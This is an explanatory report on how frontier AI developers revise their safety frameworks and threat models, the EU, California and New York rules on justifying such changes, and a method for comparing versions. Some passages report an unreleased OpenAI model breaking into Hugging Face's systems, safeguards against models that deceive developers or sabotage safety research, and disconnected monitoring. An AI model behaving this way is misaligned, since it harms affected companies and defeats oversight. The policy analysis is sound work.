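# How frontier AI developers record and justify changes to their threat models

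## Safety frameworks, threat models and the record of their revisions

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its most capable models. It lists the dangers the developer will test for, how capable a model must be before each danger becomes serious, and the protections the developer will have in place by then. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI policy research institute GovAI, eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union drew on them for their own rules.

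Developers revise their safety frameworks often, and they expected to from the start. OpenAI (2023) described the risk levels in its first framework as speculative, and Google DeepMind presented its own first version as exploratory. A revision is therefore not suspicious in itself. But a company writes its own framework and can rewrite it when the rules become inconvenient, and each revision may change what the company tests and which models it holds back.

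### The if-then rule at the centre

In most frameworks, the developer promises to take certain precautions if a model can do a certain thing. The standard example is helping novices with biological weapons. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage, and to use them. For these models, Anthropic promises a set of measures it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections. They include automated filters that screen for dangerous content, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security controls against theft of the model.

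The level of ability in the "if" is a capability threshold. A developer has to infer from tests whether a model has crossed it, and because the tests come at intervals, a model could cross between two rounds. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) addressed this with "early warning evaluations", meant to flag a model some distance before it reached the threshold. The company aimed to repeat them after every sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better training methods) and every three months of further training. If an evaluation flagged a model before the safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would pause deployment or development, or add further checks.

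Some developers set more than one threshold for the same danger. OpenAI's second framework has a "High" level, which calls for safeguards before release, and a "Critical" level, which calls for them during development. The research organisation METR, which proposed policies of this kind in 2023, compared twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found capability thresholds in nine and provisions for updating in all twelve.

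### What a threat model contains

A threshold is based on a threat model, an account of how a harm could come about. In the first version of its safety framework, Google DeepMind said it would identify the main paths by which a model could cause harm, then set the threshold at the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to do so. A company that changes its mind about the path therefore has reason to change both the threshold and the tests for it.

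A threat model can be written as a single sentence, as in this invented example: *A biology graduate asks a public chatbot for laboratory advice, makes a known pathogen that she could not have made using the internet of 2021, releases it and kills a thousand people.* A revision can alter six parts of this sentence.

| Part | In the sentence | Altered to | What happens to the testing |
|---|---|---|---|
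| Risk category | A biological weapon | A cyberattack | Testers set hacking exercises instead of laboratory problems |
| Threat actor | A biology graduate | A well-funded team of specialists | Testers recruit experts and give them harder problems |
| Capability | Advice on a known pathogen | Design of a new one | Testers probe original design work, not help with established procedures |
| Baseline | The internet of 2021 | Chatbots already on sale | Testers give the comparison group those chatbots |
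| Route to harm | Questions to a public chatbot | A stolen copy without safeguards | Security staff test whether an intruder could copy the model |
| Severity | A thousand deaths | A pandemic | Testers concentrate on agents that spread from person to person |

Only the first of these changes would show up in a list of risk categories. After any of the other five, the framework would still have a heading for biological weapons, so a reader who compared only the headings would miss the change.

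The baseline is the easiest part to overlook. Uplift, the developers' term for how much a model improves someone's ability to cause harm, depends on the baseline it is measured against. Suppose that 2 novices in 100 would succeed with the tools of 2021, 10 in 100 with chatbots already on the market, and 11 in 100 with a new model. (These numbers are also invented.) The new model adds nine successes per hundred novices compared with the 2021 tools, but only one compared with the chatbots already on the market. A developer that always compared new models with those already on the market could find each one nearly harmless while the total danger rose with every release.

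The large developers mostly compare their models with a baseline from the past. As METR quotes them, the baseline in OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons is unlimited access to the tools of 2021, and the baseline in version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework is a world without generative AI. A footnote to Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

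The moving baseline can still be defended, because withholding a model does little good if a rival already sells one just as dangerous. Anthropic calls this argument "marginal risk analysis" and attaches conditions to its own use of it. When the company relies on the argument because risk across the industry is high, it must publish what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards. When the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report containing it.

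Companies that promise to guard against biological catastrophe can also mean events of quite different severity. Anthropic's footnotes tie its threshold for novel weapons to events at least as bad as COVID-19, whereas Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) used the phrase "mass casualty event", which covers much smaller attacks.

### Revising the threat and revising the safeguard

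A developer revises its threat model when it changes its account of the danger, for example by dropping novices from a threshold. A reader should then ask whether novices have stopped being dangerous. If the developer still counts novices as a threat but replaces one filter with another, it has revised only a safeguard, and the reader should ask whether the new filter works.

The first version of Google DeepMind's safety framework listed thresholds in one table and safeguards in others, with five levels of security and four levels of protection for released models. Version 2.0 put a recommended security level, with reasons, beside each misuse threshold. For a model that helps a "low-resourced actor" towards a mass casualty event, it recommended level 2 on the five-level security scale of RAND, an American research organisation. Replacing the low-resourced actor with an expert would revise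 the threat model, whereas raising the recommendation to level 3 would revise only a safeguard.

In practice, changes to safeguards are hard to separate from changes to threat models, because the reasons for a safeguard usually include part of a threat model. Google DeepMind settled on level 2 partly because it thought people with few resources were unlikely to steal a model. Anthropic made a similar judgement in May 2025, when it amended a footnote on security so that its ASL-3 standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, such as an expert employee bent on stealing the model. Anthropic justified the weaker standard by arguing that its biological threat model involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to gain access through a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the model's filters generally, than through theft. Someone who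 thinks theft is more likely should therefore also reject the weaker standard.

Some revisions change only how often a company tests or who reviews the results. These can matter a good deal, since a threshold has no effect in months when nobody checks whether a model has reached it.

### Where developers explain their changes

The first source to check is the change log, a dated list of revisions that a developer keeps in its framework or on its website. Anthropic commits to publishing each new version of its framework on or before the day it takes effect and to recording the differences in the log. A log includes reasons for the changes, but the developer chooses which changes to list and how to describe them.

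A redline is a copy of the new version that marks every insertion and deletion against the old one. Unlike a change log, which is selective, it shows all the changes, but it doesn't give reasons for them. As of May 2026, Anthropic (2026) offered redlines on its updates page for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0. Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite, so a redline would hardly have been readable.

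Larger revisions tend to come with an announcement. OpenAI presented its second version in a blog post, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Anthropic's log entry for version 3.0 is two sentences long and refers readers to a post in which Anthropic (2026) discussed its reasons for the rewrite.

Since that rewrite, Anthropic has also had to publish Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models, every three to six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report, with separate headings for two revised thresholds. Developers also publish a system card with a model, describing its capabilities, tests and safeguards. A card may give an earlier hint that a threshold is becoming hard to apply, though this is not itself a revision. In the cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Anthropic acknowledged that it was becoming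 harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Employees sometimes explain a revision in personal posts on discussion forums, where they can be more open about motives and internal arguments, but these posts do not bind the company.

Accounts of the same revision can differ, so it is useful to read more than one. When Anthropic issued version 3.1 of its policy in April 2026, it described two minor updates on its website and wrote that neither significantly changed the policy's substance. In the log inside the document, it listed three points and called them mostly clarifications, but acknowledged that the first, on the threshold for automated research, involved "some substantive changes". Someone who read only the website would have had less reason to look closely at that threshold.

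### The versions to date

| Year | Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.0 (19 September) | Beta (18 December) | |
| 2024 | 2.0 (15 October) | | 1.0 (17 May) |
| 2025 | 2.1 (31 March), 2.2 (14 May) | Version 2 (15 April) | 2.0 (4 February), 3.0 (September) |
| 2026 | 3.0 (24 February), 3.1 (2 April), 3.2 (29 April), 3.3 (26 May), 3.4 (8 July) | | 3.1 (April) |

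Anthropic issued five versions of its safety framework in less than five months of 2026, most with small changes, while OpenAI went more than a year after April 2025 without issuing a new version of its own. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it was rewriting its framework, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By then OpenAI had found that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the company's critical level for cyberattacks, and another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two weeks after the disclosure, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the critical threshold and still referred readers to the April 2025 framework.

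A developer's safety documentation can change even during a long gap between versions of its main framework. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit new legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). It kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation, so anyone tracking OpenAI's commitments now needs to follow both documents.

### Why the reasons matter

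When a model comes close to a threshold, its developer can build the required safeguards, hold the model back or redefine the threshold. Redefining the threshold is by far the easiest option, and it is sometimes correct, because the early thresholds were guesses about models that did not yet exist. A revision can reflect either learning or convenience, and readers cannot tell which from the new text alone.

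Anthropic's October 2024 revision of its policy extended the interval between rounds of evaluations from three months to six. The company disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late, and said the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. A three-day overrun cannot justify three more months, so the case for the change depends on the claim about quality. That claim is plausible, but Anthropic published no comparison of rushed and unrushed evaluations to support it. Still, without the disclosure, an outsider reading version 2.0 would have had no reason to question the six-month interval.

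OpenAI's April 2025 revision drew the same two readings in public. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had earlier ruled out releasing anything above "medium". Experts on AI safety and security were split over the changes. The clause about rivals can be read as a realistic view of how little one company's restraint achieves, or as an excuse written in advance.

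A change to a framework can reflect what a developer has learned and also be convenient for it. GovAI concluded of Anthropic's 2026 rewrite that honesty about constraints is better, on balance, than commitments a company will not keep in practice. That seems right, but it makes the stated reason for a change more important, since the weaker text is the same whether or not the developer is open about why it made the change. Under a norm Anthropic has adopted for its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, it will try not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it failed to meet it. The norm does not extend to the capability thresholds. For those, outsiders depend on the developer's explanation, which some laws now require, and on how much of it anyone else can check. The evidence grade used in later sections measures how much can be checked, on a scale from 0 to 4.

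## What laws, codes and company promises require

Developers at first chose whether to explain changes to their safety frameworks, but some are now legally required to do so. In July 2025 the European Union published a code of practice for advanced AI models, and two months later California enacted SB 53. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three require developers to give a reason for a change, but they differ on who can read it.

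| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Change that needs a reason | Any update | A "material modification" | A "material modification" |
| Deadline | Five business days after approval | 30 days | 30 days |
| Reader of the reason | The EU's AI Office; the public may get a summary | The public | The public |
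| Enforcer | European Commission | State Attorney General | State Attorney General |

### The European code

The code is voluntary. Companies that sign it can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following it, and others must show compliance some other way. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that deals with frameworks.

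A chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires every update to a developer's Framework to have a version number, a date and a change log "describing how and why the Framework has been updated". The chapter makes no exception for small changes.

Signatories must also reassess their frameworks every 12 months, counting from the day they put a model on the market. They must do so sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the framework's adequacy or their adherence to it. The code's examples include a planned change to model development that could make the risks unacceptable, and evidence that a safeguard has weakened or that a model has gained new abilities. A serious incident or near miss can also count, even if it involves another company's model. If one developer's model breaks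 into another company's computers, rivals with similar models may have to reassess their frameworks too.

The assessment covers adequacy and adherence. For adequacy, the company asks whether its framework suits the risks of its models, given how it develops and sells them now and how it expects to over the next 12 months. For adherence, it must record every time it failed to follow the framework since the last assessment, and why. A lapse like the three-day overrun that Anthropic disclosed in 2024 would belong in this record. If the company sees a risk of further lapses, it must write a plan to prevent them.

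A record like this would be useful for judging revisions. Someone who knew that a company had missed a commitment in March and deleted it in June would be more suspicious of the June change log. But staff at the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, are best placed to make that comparison, because signatories must give the office unredacted access to each updated framework, keep records of their key decisions on risk, and produce those records on request.

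The public gets much less. A signatory has to publish only a summary of its framework and updates, with commercially sensitive material removed if it wishes, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, the code's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. It doesn't have to publish the summary if all its models count as no more dangerous than ones already judged safe. A company could therefore write a full and honest change log that the public never sees.

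The Commission also had little power to enforce the code's rules on revisions at first. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), it could not request information, demand access to models or recall them until August 2026.

### California's SB 53

California requires companies to give public reasons for changes, which makes its law more useful to outsiders. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies its framework rules to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. They need to update it only "as appropriate", so a company can meet the review requirement without changing anything.

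A company that makes a material modification must publish the new text and "a justification for that modification within 30 days". The 30 days presumably run from the change, so a weaker rule could be in force for almost a month before anyone outside the company knew of it.

The law doesn't define a material modification, so the developer is the first to judge whether a change is material. The phrase also appears in the law's definition of a frontier model, but there it refers to further training, not changes to documents. Changing a weapons threshold to refer to experts instead of novices would be material on any sensible reading, while correcting a typo would not. Changes that a developer calls clarifications are harder to judge. Anthropic described most of the changes in version 3.1 that way, but acknowledged that one threshold had changed in substance. A closing provision requires courts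 to interpret the law liberally in favour of its purposes, which include transparency. This favours disclosure in doubtful cases, but only once a case reaches court.

The duty also covers only some dangers. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Large-scale manipulation of voters is not on the list. By contrast, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that draws mainly on the EU code, includes harmful manipulation among four risks that a developer always assesses.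 A developer subject only to California's law could apparently stop assessing manipulation without publishing a reason.

Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must then describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for any company the duty covers. Only the Attorney General can sue. A company can incur the penalty if it fails to publish a required document or to follow its own framework, so a voluntary promise is enforceable for as long as it stays in the framework. This gives companies a reason to remove promises they may not keep, and the main obstacle to doing so is the duty to justify the removal.

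### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of what they had been, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Developers will face a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

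The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amending bill, follows California's rules on revisions almost word for word. It has the same yearly review and 30-day deadline, and it also leaves "material modification" undefined. Both require a developer to describe how it handles each required topic, such as setting thresholds, but only *S. 8828* requires it to do so "in detail". A more detailed framework gives outsiders more to compare when the next version appears.

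New York may also end up with clearer rules. The Act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can write regulations and consider further publication requirements. The office could use that power to define a material modification or to specify what a justification must contain, but it is not required to do either.

### How good the reason must be

None of these texts sets a standard of evidence for the reasons developers give when they change their frameworks. The EU code requires a change log to explain why the framework changed, but a sentence such as "we revised this threshold to reflect our current understanding" would arguably be enough. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a "justification" but do not define the word.

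The code by Samwald and colleagues requires "high scientific and technical rigour" in model tests, and explains at length what this involves: large enough samples, test conditions that resemble the real world, and results that other researchers can reproduce. It sets no similar standard for the change log, though it could have. It does contain an indirect check, because a framework must justify its risk tiers, which are roughly its thresholds. A signatory that moves a threshold must therefore justify the new one in its framework, but that justification isn't evidence that the old threshold was wrong.

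Both American laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A developer therefore takes a legal risk if it invents a reason for a revision, but probably not if it gives a true but uninformative one.

### What the companies promise

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic promises to log the differences between versions, but the promise does not cover the reasons for them.

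In practice, Anthropic usually gives some reasons. In the log entry for version 3.4, it explains at length why it revised its threshold for automated research and why it now shows fully unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff. Its only explanation for the new weapons threshold in version 3.3 is that it is meant "to better track the threat model of concern". The entry for version 3.2 lists new powers for the Long-Term Benefit Trust without a reason. Anthropic's policy doesn't require it to give reasons, so if it stopped, the outside reviewer it commissions about once a year to check its procedural commitments would have no grounds to object.

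Anthropic has made a firmer promise about its Risk Reports, each of which must set out the threat models the company assesses and its criteria for choosing them. Anyone can compare two successive reports and see whether a threat model has disappeared, even if the log has no entry for the change.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind concentrate on when and how they will review their frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) provides for a review at least once a year, and the company's internal Safety Advisory Group examines proposed changes and makes a recommendation. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 also provides for a yearly review. The review comes earlier if the company has reasonable grounds to think that the framework's adequacy or its own adherence has suffered, which is almost the same trigger as in the EU code. Neither company promises in these clauses to publish its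 reasons for a change, so the legal duties matter most for these revisions.

### Which document the duty covers

The legal duties may not cover the documents that outsiders watch most closely. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, to meet the law's requirements. *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) quoted the company's view that under the law, transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Anthropic completely rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy two months after publishing the framework.

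In a footnote on this separation, the current policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, for dangers such as threats to human existence, and leaves statutory definitions like California's to separate compliance documents. Anthropic says it wants to keep the policy focused on its most important measures instead of expanding it to cover every legal obligation. This is reasonable, because an accident that kills 60 people counts under SB 53 but is far from a threat to human existence. But the separation also means that the duty to justify changes most naturally applies to the compliance framework. If Anthropic raised a threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy and left the compliance framework alone, it could argue that SB 53 didn't require it to justify the change.

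OpenAI similarly uses two documents. It designates its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, as its framework under California's law and as the public summary of its framework under the EU code. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond the law. Those extra practices are the ones it could most easily drop without a public justification.

California's Attorney General could dispute this reading. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Responsible Scaling Policy and the Preparedness Framework both seem to fit that definition, whatever the companies call them. But the law requires a company to publish *a* framework, and a company that publishes one covering every required topic appears to have complied. This second reading seems stronger.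 If every document with safety protocols counted, companies would have to publish and justify changes to internal manuals too. They would also have good reason to stop making voluntary promises that go beyond the law.

Developers can still choose to combine these documents. METR's template puts the EU code's requirements and California's in a single document, with a section on assessments and a change log, although METR cautions that the template may not comply fully with either. A developer that used one document for everything would have to publish a reason for every material change to it.

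Companies can't avoid California's ban on misleading statements by dividing their documents. The ban applies to anything a developer says about catastrophic risk, so a false explanation in Anthropic's change log could break the law even if Anthropic didn't have to give one.

Published justifications under SB 53 are also hard to identify. None of the 2026 entries in the Responsible Scaling Policy's log mentions the law, though several give reasons that might satisfy it. A justification for a change to the compliance framework should appear with that framework. OpenAI's May 2026 announcement is another possible example. If the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's legal framework until then, replacing it with a new document was arguably a material modification, and the stated purpose of aligning with new legal requirements could count as a justification.

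Anyone tracking a developer can save dated copies of its voluntary policy and its legal framework and, when a threshold changes in the policy, check whether the framework changes too. If the framework changes materially, the developer must publish a justification within 30 days. If the framework doesn't change, the voluntary threshold may never have been part of the legal commitment.

### Alleged breaches and official action

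The first public dispute under SB 53 came about a month after the law took effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking its own Preparedness Framework. The framework required safeguards against a model that deceives its developer or sabotages safety research, and the group claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them.

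OpenAI denied this. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had explained this reading in the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI believed the model lacked such autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive test and relied on proxies. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

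The dispute is about whether OpenAI changed its framework. If the company narrowed the rule, it made a modification, quite possibly a material one, and should have published a revised framework with reasons. It did not have to justify anything if it only spelled out what it had always meant. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, took the view that OpenAI had narrowed the rule and said the original text did not look ambiguous to him. Even on OpenAI's account, the timing was poor, because it published the clarification together with the model that benefited from it. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have settled the wording before the release.

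California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation into the complaint. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented the safeguards at issue in the complaint, which are meant to protect against misaligned models used on a large scale inside the company.

In a public letter to OpenAI on 4 August, state attorneys general (2026) accused the company of "unprecedented and alarming misconduct" and wrote that it may have violated state and federal law, including consumer protection law. They cited press reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. No court had ruled on the accusations when they sent the letter, but it shows that a state can use laws other than SB 53 when it believes a company has misled people about safety.

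Later in August, OpenAI called on California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. One expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. That may be part of OpenAI's motive, but a stricter law could still be better.

Outsiders will have trouble proving most breaches, because a company can stop following a rule without changing its framework. Employees are more likely to notice. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the Attorney General, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to report it internally. From 2027, the Attorney General must publish an anonymized yearly summary of such employee reports.

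## Finding every change between two versions

Only the old and new texts together give a complete record of a revision. To find every change, a reader has to get both versions, check their dates, compare the wording, sort the differences by the part of the threat model they affect, and look for each one in the developer's own notes. Anthropic's move from version 2.2 to version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026 is a useful worked example of a hard case, because the company rewrote the whole policy and listed no redline.

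### Obtaining and dating the texts

Developers keep their records in quite different forms.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the notes are | A log at the end of the policy, plus entries on a web page | An appendix to version 2, plus a box in its main text | A section on past updates, plus notes in blog posts |
| Dates | On every entry | On the document as a whole | On the notes |
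| Earlier versions | All linked from the web page | Not listed in the framework | Online as separate files |
| Redlines | For 2.2 and 3.1 to 3.3 | None known | None known |

Google DeepMind added its April 2026 note to a September 2025 blog post. Someone who watched only for new posts would have missed it, so old announcements are worth rechecking.

Other developers' revisions can be harder to trace. xAI replaced its February 2025 draft framework with a finished version that August, and comparing the two requires a copy of the draft. Microsoft, Amazon and xAI must log their updates under the EU code, but the public may never see the full logs. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

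Web pages change without notice, so saving dated copies is useful. A copy of Anthropic's updates page from 1 July 2026 ends at version 3.3 because version 3.4 came out a week later. Version 3.4 appears to be the latest as of early December.

The two texts should be consecutive versions. A reader who compared versions 2.0 and 3.0 of Anthropic's policy would think that version 3.0 first excluded sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard, but Anthropic had made that change nine months earlier, in version 2.2.

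A reader can also compare the dates of the changes with those of the company's other safety decisions. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, the same month it narrowed the security standard they had to meet. Its notes on version 2.2 don't mention the activation. The timing alone proves nothing, but it is a reason to examine the narrowed standard first.

A document can also take effect before the developer publishes it. In February 2026, Anthropic gave its staff a revised policy on reporting noncompliance, and it published the policy on 24 March.

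### Comparing the wording

For a light revision, software that compares the two texts word by word will find most of the changes. Text copied from a PDF contains page numbers, stray spaces and broken lines, which the software will flag as changes unless someone removes them first.

Substantive edits can be very small. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to update the public text before any change took effect. In version 3.0, it promised to do so on or before the effective date, so the public may now learn of a change on the day it takes effect.

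Footnotes and appendices need the same attention as the main text, because developers often put the exact definitions there. In Version 2.2, the summary table says that a model reaches the threshold for basic weapons if it helps people "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon, while the detailed definition in the appendix requires only help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" one. A model that could help only with obtaining a weapon would cross the threshold under the appendix's wording but perhaps not under the table's. Comparing the old summary with the new one would show no difference on this point.

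Comparison software doesn't help with a complete rewrite, since almost every line differs. The reader then has to list each commitment in the old text and look for it in the new one. Searching for keywords helps, but the reader has to check where each match appears. "CBRN", the abbreviation for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, still appears in version 3.0, but only in log entries about earlier versions. A reader who merely counted matches would think that version 3.0 still covered all four kinds of weapon.

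Developers also rename and split risk categories. OpenAI's first framework had a category called Model Autonomy. In the second, OpenAI split it into three: self-improvement, long-range autonomy, and autonomous replication and adaptation (a model's ability to survive, copy itself and acquire resources). Only self-improvement stayed among the Tracked Categories, for which OpenAI sets thresholds and prepares safeguards. The other two became Research Categories, which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds.

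### Radiological and nuclear weapons at Anthropic

Sorting the differences by the part of the threat model they affect shows which ones matter. The table sorts them for Anthropic's threshold for basic weapons, using the detailed definition in version 2.2.

| Part | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk category | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical and biological weapons |
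| Threat actor | People with a basic technical background, funding and up to a year | People with a basic technical background |
| Capability | Significant help to obtain, produce or deploy a weapon | Significant help to create or obtain a weapon and deploy it |
| Baseline | Online resources of 2023 | None stated |
| Severity | None stated | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" |

The change in the first row is the easiest to notice. Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its thresholds without explaining why in the new policy, the log entry or the announcement that the entry links to. GovAI noticed the removal and suggested that Anthropic may now consider these weapons unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

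That guess fits radiological weapons better than nuclear ones. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion and would probably kill far fewer people than a pandemic, so the new condition on severity might have excluded it anyway. A nuclear weapon would plainly meet the condition, so Anthropic would need another reason to leave it out. One possible reason is that amateurs can't get the material for a bomb, but Anthropic doesn't make that argument in any of the three places.

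Anthropic has a separate usage policy, so the removal doesn't mean that it will let its Claude models help build a bomb. The company may also still test for nuclear knowledge, but since February 2026 its thresholds have not committed it to do so, and a future decision to stop testing would not appear in the framework.

Anthropic also fell short of its promise, made in version 2.2, to record "any differences" from the previous text in a change log. Its two-sentence entry for version 3.0 doesn't satisfy any literal reading of that promise. A full list of changes would have run to many pages, so it's understandable that nobody wrote one, but even a short list should include the deletion of two kinds of weapon.

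OpenAI had made a similar change ten months earlier, moving nuclear and radiological capabilities from its Tracked Categories to its Research Categories. It listed the move in its appendix and gave reasons in the main text. It argued that the expertise needed for a working nuclear weapon is classified, that fissile material is hard to get, and that nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. Outsiders can dispute these reasons, for instance by pointing out that radiological weapons don't need fissile material. Anthropic published no reasons with its change, so outsiders can't dispute its reasoning in the same way.

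The missing baseline may matter more than the missing weapons categories. Under version 2.2, Anthropic measured a model's help against what attackers could do with the online resources of 2023. It said it wanted to see how much risk the current generation of models was creating compared with that year. Version 3.0 has no such comparison, so its wording would have let Anthropic measure new models against the chatbots already on sale. There is no sign that it did, and by version 3.4 it had added the footnote on a 2023 baseline for novel weapons. GovAI's careful comparison of the two versions covered the missing categories but not the missing baseline.

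A full list of the old commitments would reveal other omissions. In version 2.2, Anthropic kept cyber operations under "ongoing assessment" and promised to test models for them before or after release. It also acknowledged in a footnote that highly persuasive models might be dangerous, but considered the danger too poorly understood to make a commitment about it. Version 3.0 has no equivalent of either passage.

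### Matching the differences to the developer's notes

The last step is to look for each difference in everything the developer published about the revision. For Anthropic, this means both the log and the web page, because neither is consistently more complete. On the web page, Anthropic described version 2.1 as adding a general commitment to reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Anthropic disclosed only in the log that it had also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. The web page's account of version 3.1 omitted one change, to how Anthropic uses internal feedback on its Risk Reports.

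Anthropic was more candid about version 2.0 on the web page than in the log. The first version of the policy had required a sixfold buffer of effective compute between current models and a threshold. In the log, Anthropic explained that it had dropped the figure because the science of evaluations was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. On the web page, it admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. Someone who reads both notes learns that the company deleted a rule it had partly failed to follow. The scientific reason may be sound, but someone who read only the log would not have known to question it.

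The list of policy changes in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report can serve as a check on the other two. It covers changes since the last report, rather than since the last version of the policy, so one list can cover several revisions.

The labels in a log also need careful reading because they can understate a change. In 2024, Anthropic recorded under a heading beginning with "Clarified" that it had removed a commitment to protect models at the lower ASL-2 level against distillation, in which an outsider trains a new model on an existing model's answers. Anthropic's reason was that ASL-2 models weren't yet dangerous enough for distillation to matter.

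OpenAI listed twelve "key changes" in the appendix to version 2. Four begin with "Clarify", including the one that covers the disputed clause about rivals' releases. The list includes the removal of persuasion within an item about updating the Tracked Categories, but it omits the breakup of Model Autonomy. OpenAI explained that change in a box in the main text, saying that its threat models for the two demoted parts were not yet mature enough.

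A difference that appears in none of a developer's notes scores 0 on the evidence grade. A vague item in the log may have been meant to cover the change, as in the dispute over OpenAI's testing of fine-tuned models, so this is worth checking before giving that score.

### OpenAI's promise to test fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts a finished model to a particular purpose. An attacker could use it to remove a model's refusals or to improve its knowledge of a subject such as virology. In its first framework, OpenAI said it would evaluate not only the base model but also versions fine-tuned for the misuse in question, with no safeguards in place. It wanted to see the worst that someone could do with the model.

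In April 2025 Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the company had reduced this commitment in version 2 but left the reduction out of its list of changes.

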